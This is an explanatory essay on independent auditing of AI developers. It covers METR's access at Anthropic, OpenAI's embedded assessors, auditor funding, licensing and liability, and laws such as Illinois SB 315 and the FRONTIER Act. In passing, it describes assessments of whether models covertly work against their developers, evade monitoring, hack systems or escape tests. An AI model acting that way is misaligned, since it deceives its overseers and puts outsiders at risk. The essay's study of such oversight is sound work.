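On 15 October, Anthropic announced much better terms for the non-profit METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

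Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly defined questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can | Much the same as in tier 2 |

SecureBio is in tier 1. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterward. Starting with limited access is reasonable while a company learns whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But a new evaluator then needs the company's goodwill to gain more rights, and has to earn it while the company still approves everything it publishes.

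### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test models for safety risks, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors' access would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

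The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
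| Goodfire | What do the models' internals show about faults during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | A continuing collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did OpenAI's tests miss? | Samples of saved copies, test records and monitoring records from that run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring under discussion | OpenAI's standard practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions. |
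| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

METR can set its own priorities within the selected run, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list of tests. But OpenAI acknowledged that the work is narrower than METR had proposed. Of the four, Goodfire looks the least like an auditor, since its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An assessor has a conflict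 of interest if its client might buy it, even if it has refused one approach.

The terms of Apollo's assessment of OpenAI limit what Apollo can learn and publish. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo agree on which models, periods and questions the assessment covers, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how redactions affect them, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that becomes public. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

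Critics said this fell short of Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both positions.

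Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment teams. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article lists largely match the published terms.

Restricting the auditor's access to staff seriously weakens an audit. In the invented example, the auditor learned only from a clerk's chance remark that text from the assistant was reaching suppliers. If the company had chosen whom the auditor could interview, it might have left the clerk out, even without meaning to hide anything.

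Employees also need to feel safe talking to auditors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whatever their reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about answering an assessor's questions.

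### Who appoints and who pays

If the audited company appoints the auditor, the audit can start quickly and needs no new law. The company also knows which skills auditing its system requires. Without these advantages, METR might not be inside Anthropic. But the company can also pass over an evaluator known for being strict.

Instead of letting developers choose their auditors, a regulator could appoint them or draw them at random from an approved list. A random draw removes the auditor's incentive to please the developer, but it should be limited to auditors with the right speciality, since an expert in payment software may know nothing about viruses. For frontier developers, the list might have only two or three names for each speciality. A regulator might then do better to appoint the auditor itself and rotate the appointment every few years.

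The simplest way to fund an auditor is to charge the audited company a fee, so that whoever creates the risk pays for checking it. If companies paid the same fee into a central pool, they would still fund the checking and the auditor would depend less on any one client, but somebody would need the authority to collect the fee. Governments could also pay auditors from taxes, but people who gain nothing from the system would then share the cost.

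Some evaluators refuse payment. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic has discussed pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own funding. This removes the pressure of a fee but leaves the evaluator dependent on donors, and few donors could pay for regular audits of a whole industry.

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to grant access. METR and Redwood Research say they took no instruction from OpenAI about their conclusions on the Hugging Face attack, and they stood by their findings. But they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced some of their drafting and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes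 at a cost". Changing who pays won't make evaluators independent if the company can still refuse them access next time.

### Who may publish

Companies have good reasons to check an auditor's report before publication. It might describe an unfixed security flaw, reveal a customer's data or show competitors how to train a better model. If the company can approve or reject the whole text, it can prevent these disclosures, but it can also suppress findings because they are embarrassing.

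Redaction for listed reasons is a better compromise, particularly if the evaluator can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Readers can at least see that something is missing. But the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training method might explain both why a model deceives its users and why it outperforms its rivals. The company would then have a legitimate reason to remove the passage that readers most need.

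An arbitrator bound to secrecy could settle such cases by reading the full passage and deciding what to publish. The arbitrator would need to be fast, since a ruling months after a model's release would be of little use. Letting the evaluator decide alone would avoid that delay, but one careless decision could permanently expose a secret. A regulator could receive the full report for the most sensitive findings, while the public gets the redacted one.

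The invented company's report raises fewer of these problems. Disclosing that the waiting period was zero would help fraudsters until the fault was fixed, so the auditor could publish that finding afterwards. The finding reveals nothing a competitor could use.

### Who licenses auditors, and who is liable

If nobody licenses auditors, anyone can sell a favourable opinion. Under a licensing system, an auditor who issues false reports can lose their licence, which is a stronger threat than losing one client. Governments could issue licences themselves or authorise private bodies to certify systems. Some proposals call these bodies independent verification organisations.

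Licensing also creates a risk of what economists call capture, in which the industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit focused on civil liberties, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also warns of "regulatory moats", which are requirements that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. OpenAI could easily afford a $300,000 audit, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest assurance level, but the same audit could put a start-up with $1 million in the bank out of business. Basing requirements on how much harm a system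 could do would reduce this problem, since a small company with a tightly bounded system would need a much smaller audit.

CDT also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may overlook harm to civil rights. A licensing body staffed by specialists in cyberattacks and pathogens might approve auditors who would not check whether a hiring system discriminates.

Legal liability would give auditors another reason to be careful, because people who relied on a wrong opinion could sue for their losses. But a small non-profit auditor could not survive a claim for a catastrophe, and it might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Auditors who feared such claims might refuse difficult work or qualify their opinions so heavily that the opinions became useless.

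A narrower rule would make auditors liable for negligence but not for every mistake. Suppose the invented auditor had reported that clause 4 was met after reading only the design document. A competent auditor would have checked the live settings, so a supplier who lost money because of the missing waiting period would have a fair claim. If the loss came instead from a flaw in the payment software that nobody in the field knew how to find, the auditor should not have to pay. Courts would need an accepted standard of competent work to apply this rule, and auditing of frontier models doesn't yet have one. A cap on damages, such as ten times the fee, could keep small auditors in business until the field has such a standard.

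### Too few auditors

These choices are harder to make well when there are few auditors. In August 2026, independent evaluators were a little-known part of the industry, and the main ones were small groups such as METR, Apollo and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the obstacle is partly money, because evaluation needs "a viable business model".

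The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the effect of this shortage. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on site, which grew to six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. A larger team could have read more of the transcripts itself.

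Ordinary systems would need far more auditors. If auditing a system like the invoice assistant takes 30 working days, an auditor who works 220 days a year can complete about seven audits. Annual audits of 10,000 such systems would require nearly 1,400 auditors. Many could come from accounting and computer security, because most of the invoice assistant's clauses concern payment software, login permissions and network settings. Few accountants could judge whether a developer had removed a model's knowledge of virology, so the shortage of auditors for frontier companies will probably last longer.

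AI companies are also the most obvious employers for people with those skills, and they can pay more than a non-profit. This creates another conflict of interest, since an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods. A rule that kept evaluators from joining a company they had recently assessed would reduce the temptation to go easy on it, but it would make the job less attractive to people who are already scarce.

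### When nobody has to act on a finding

An auditor can be independent and competent and still have no effect. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast reports that she pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. CDT cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which required audits that appear to have been too narrow to change much.

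The OpenAI agreements are mostly about finding problems. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer by examining how test results affect decisions to release a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI released models despite bad results, it could report this, within the limits on publication, but could not stop a release.

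The invented company accepted consequences in advance by making the assistant's payment login depend on the auditor's renewal. An auditor who finds the waiting period set to zero can refuse to renew the login until the company corrects the setting. A frontier developer could make a similar commitment by publishing, before an assessment starts, which findings would delay a release and who would check the repair. The developer could easily abandon a voluntary commitment under competitive pressure, but people would at least be able to see it do so.

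### Insurers and buyers

Insurers and customers can also attach consequences to an audit's result, and both have reason to want an accurate audit. If an auditor wrongly approves the invoice assistant, an insurer that covers the assistant's mistakes has to pay for them. The insurer could choose the auditor itself, charge a higher premium after a poor result, or refuse cover.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, built its business on this idea. It developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, safety and reliability, and it links certification to insurance. A company selling an AI agent to a cautious customer can offer both the certificate and the insurance. The start-up loses money if the standard misses serious faults, at least where it bears part of the insured losses. But it also gains customers if the standard is easy to pass,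 so outsiders should compare the failures of certified and uncertified systems before relying on it.

Other supporters of audits have commercial interests too. Accenture is paid to evaluate Anthropic, and a rule requiring outside assessments would bring work to all evaluators. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits but doesn't sell them. Claims about how many audits the world needs deserve the same scrutiny as an AI company's claims about its own safety, though a commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

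Insurers may not pay for much auditing of small systems. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year that the invoice assistant loses a full day's €400,000, which makes the expected loss €4,000 a year. If a good audit cuts that chance to 0.25%, the insurer saves €3,000 a year, which doesn't cover an audit costing €30,000. The audit is easier to justify if a vendor sells the same assistant to 100 companies, because the shared part then costs each of them €300. Each company would still need someone to check its own settings.

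Large buyers can ask for more than insurers can. A government department or a bank could refuse to buy any AI system without a recent audit, name the clauses the audit must cover and choose the auditor. This works only if the buyer reads the report. A purchasing officer who just needs a certificate will accept the cheapest one, and vendors will look for auditors who supply it.

Insurers and buyers also care mainly about their own losses. The invented company's insurer would not ask whether small suppliers get paid late, because it doesn't have to compensate them. Ordinary insurance also can't cover the worst outcomes people fear from frontier models, since a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer. An insurer that excludes such events from its policies has no financial reason to ask an auditor about them.

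## What laws and agreements require

Insurers and buyers mainly protect themselves, so people outside their contracts have to rely on the law. Three questions help show how much a law or agreement protects those people: Does it require a limit on what an AI system can do or reach? Does it require an outside audit? Does the auditor check the limit itself or only the company's procedures? The last question matters because the two kinds of audit can give opposite results. An auditor who checked only the invented company's procedures might have missed the waiting period of zero.

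None of the laws, bills and agreements below sets a fixed limit like the assistant's €5,000 ceiling. Several require an outside audit, but the auditor usually checks the company's conduct against rules the company largely wrote.

| Instrument | Status | Limit on the system? | Outside audit? | What the outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No fixed limit, but the developer must state an intended purpose | Only for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval | Quality management, documents and, if necessary, the system itself |
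| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | No | Yes, with two exceptions | The model's potential for large-scale harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | No | Yes, every year | Compliance with the act and the company's internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | No | No, but they regulate auditors | Whatever another law requires |
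| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | Nothing |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill from July 2026 | No | Yes, every year | The company's own framework and, for the largest developers, whether it reduces risk enough |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026, voluntary for companies | None published | A government review before release | The model, against unpublished criteria |
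| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Only in general terms | Yes | Whether the company's controls work as intended |

Limits on personal data come mainly from the GDPR's duty of data minimisation. The state laws on AI safety and the FRONTIER Act cover developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented company bought its model ready-made, so these developers' duties would not apply to it even if it moved to Chicago.

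### Intended purpose and self-assessment in the EU

Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system has to state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. This resembles clauses 1 and 2 of the invoice assistant's specification. The developer also has to manage the risks of the intended use and of any misuse it can reasonably foresee, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, but it does not have to make other uses impossible. The act bans a few practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, but these bans do not limit what a model is capable of.

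The invoice assistant is not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not among the eight areas on the act's list, which include hiring, education and policing. It would become high-risk if the head of accounts started using it to measure how well each clerk catches forgeries, because monitoring workers' performance is on the list. The company would also take on the developer's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

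Article 43 of the act determines who checks that a high-risk system complies. In seven of the eight areas, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documents and then declares that the system complies. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same if they have fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. Systems built into products that already need outside approval, such as some medical devices, are assessed as part of that approval.

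A notified body can do much of what the invented company's auditor did. It examines the documents, runs its own tests if the developer's tests don't convince it, and can ask for access to the trained model as a last resort. But software that ranks job applicants doesn't need this examination, even though a biased ranking could harm far more people than an error in the invoice assistant.

The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 in the listed areas and from August 2027 for products. In July 2026, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

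The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause large-scale harm, and it requires the developer to test the model and reduce the risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator, which could happen often because so few are available. The evaluators test the model itself, which is more than most of the American rules require.

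### What an auditor checks in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

The act's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

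Each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given responsibility for safety and enough power to carry it out. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), interprets the audit clause more narrowly, as covering only the part of the act about the framework.

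On either reading, the auditor checks a technical limit only if the developer wrote one into its framework. For example, one developer might write that its test machines have no route to the internet, while another writes that it takes appropriate measures to secure its tests. The first developer's auditor has to look for a route, but the second's can confirm that staff met and chose some measures, even if a route exists. The developer that made the more useful promise is therefore more likely to get a bad report.

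A developer could follow a weak safety framework perfectly and receive a clean audit report, and existing frameworks suggest that this is a real problem. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

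The act gives the auditor better access than many evaluators have negotiated for themselves. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

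The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the act adopts only part of the Gujarat reform. It is unclear whether a commercial partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would count as a financial interest.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the penalties.

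The state may also have trouble finding auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Latham & Watkins says that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

### Rules for auditors, and rules without audits

California enacted two measures on AI auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring interested parties together to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.

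Neither measure makes a developer hire an auditor. An early draft of California's AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. It defined an AI auditor as anyone who assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party. If the final law kept that definition, a small research group might have to register before it could examine a model for a customer. Registration could keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also reduce the already small number of auditors.

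A 2026 Virginia law directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license verification organisations, so a licensing bill could follow in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and distinguishes it from an audit requirement. A developer whose framework promised little outside assessment would be required to do little.

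The bill described in the New York State Senate's *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) would require third parties to verify compliance with the state's AI rules. Senator Gounardes introduced it in May 2026, and a matching bill went to a State Assembly committee. If it became law, New York's rules would be closer to those of Illinois but, as in Illinois, auditors would verify compliance with transparency and safety rules that set no fixed technical limits.

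### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding of these proposals is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create two kinds of outside checks and apply them according to a developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual audit of whether the developer follows its own framework |
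| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, and an assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

These thresholds would cover some developers that the Illinois act does not. For example, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on a model and earned only $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but would be exempt from the Illinois audit because its revenue is too low.

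The assessment of very large developers comes closest to an audit of results. The verification organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and handling of detected risks are adequate, and whether the developer follows them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass with an almost empty one.

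But the standard for "adequate" is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If assessors simply compared expected values, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Few people would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from a power station. The Future of Life Institute's tiers would instead set a maximum risk, however large the benefits.

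The bill would give verification organisations a reason to be strict. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would counteract the usual temptation to please the client, but it might also lead organisations to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, making the serious ones harder to find. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval.

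A federal law of this kind could also change what developers must do in Illinois. The Illinois act lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of its own once a state agency has decided that the federal rules are substantially equivalent.

Another federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, doubts that a computing-power threshold is a good way to decide which models such laws should cover. A developer can stay just below the threshold, and further training that uses little computation can add abilities to a finished model. She would keep the threshold as a first screen and add tests of what the model can do.

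### A secret review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a different kind of outside check. It instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The order does not require the group's assessment methods to be published. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework by 1 August and that people expected it to resemble evaluations already under way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House then briefed the main AI companies but kept the document private.

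Government testers can examine the model itself, and they may know about threats that private auditors don't. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the testers compare the model with a definite limit. A customer who learns that a model completed the review also can't tell what requirements it met, or whether a model can fail.

De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review models with advanced cyber abilities and that some test methods should stay secret, but she objects to secret rules. Officials have long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under export control, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She proposes doing the same for AI. She also wants a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons, a right of appeal, and release of the model by default when the review period ends.

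The review is voluntary, because an executive order cannot create duties unless a law already gives the government that power. De Mooy points out that companies may feel they have little choice. That same summer, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 commits each company to four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists them as technical controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure faults are fixed.

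One commitment in the accord comes close to a limit on what the systems can do. The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord doesn't define "unintended", so nobody can test whether the companies keep the promise. The invented company's draft ban on "suspicious" payments has the same problem.

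The external auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so two auditors could approve very different levels of protection. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, although the companies say they will meet to develop standards.

On 3 December, officials met the companies again and set dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

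| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, even though the auditors will presumably use those standards. If a company asks its auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later judge its own work. A company could avoid this by publishing its standards before agreeing on the scope of the audit.

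### Fixed limits or duties to manage risk

Most of these instruments call for companies to manage risk but let them choose the limits. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-author Colton Crum defend this approach. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to set fixed paths for it, and that rigid barriers would also block useful but unforeseen developments. They favour management-based regulation, which requires companies to identify their own risks and control them under human oversight. They compare it to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom to move as long as somebody holds the other end firmly.

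Legislators should be cautious about setting numerical limits in law, as the invoice assistant example shows. A legal ceiling of €5,000 per payment would suit a company that buys office supplies but would stop a shipbuilder's assistant from paying for steel. Legislators would also have to revise the ceiling as prices rose, and a rule written for payments would not cover a system that screens job applicants.

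A company can perform all its management duties and still run a dangerous system. It can hold the meetings, write the risk assessment and appoint the responsible manager without anyone checking the live system's settings. Regulators also know less about the system than the company does, so they will find it hard to challenge a risk assessment that looks thorough.

Legislators could require a company to set limits without choosing them. A law could say that anyone who lets an AI system make payments must state a maximum loss per day, enforce that limit in software outside the model, and have an outsider test it. The shipbuilder and the office could then choose different figures. A careless company might choose €50 million, but its insurer, bank and auditor would at least see the figure and could object.

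A uniform limit makes more sense for a few dangers. In October, for example, scientists proposed a default air gap for models that can carry out cyberattacks. If such a model escapes during a test, it can harm outsiders in much the same way whichever company runs it, so there is less reason to let each company choose its own rule. However, developers could not study how such a model behaves on a real network unless somebody had the authority to grant exceptions.

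### Mandatory audits or promises that a court can enforce

The second choice is between requiring audits by law and relying on voluntary commitments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues for voluntary commitments in a commentary on the White House accord. Companies can change these commitments as the technology changes, and can pick the auditor they think best without waiting for a government to license one. An audit can also find faults before they cause harm. If something goes wrong, the audit records may help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

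The promises may also be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and then does not get one could face an FTC case.

The FTC could easily show that a company had hired no auditor by 31 December, but it would find it much harder to show that the company's controls were not "robust", because the accord sets no test for that word. The dates announced in December therefore make the accord easier to enforce. But because the White House published them, a company might argue that it never made those promises to its customers. A company can also withdraw a promise, after which the FTC could act only on what happened before.

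Cato acknowledges several other gaps. A new developer that never signs the commitments cannot be accused of breaking them. Smaller companies did not help write the commitments, which courts may later treat as the industry's standard. Nobody has said whether a good audit report would protect a company from legal action, or what penalties the government may impose. Cato worries that this leaves the executive branch too much discretion.

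A statute addresses some of these problems because it applies to every developer above the threshold, including those that signed no agreement, and sets the penalties in advance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as part of a broader move from asking developers to document how they manage risk to having outsiders verify that work. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the act, which suggests that at least some large developers would accept a mandatory audit.

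Cato is right that mandatory audits have drawbacks. A legislature that fixes the audit method too early may lock in a poor one, because evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, and a developer that operates nationwide may end up preparing similar reports for several states. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds more consistency, because Illinois, California and New York use nearly the same definitions and thresholds.

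The two approaches can also work in sequence. The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Audits under the accord will begin about a year before the first ones in Illinois. If the companies publish what their auditors examined and how, legislators could learn which checks find real faults before making them mandatory. However, the accord commits the auditors to report only to each company's board committee, so a company could keep that information to itself.
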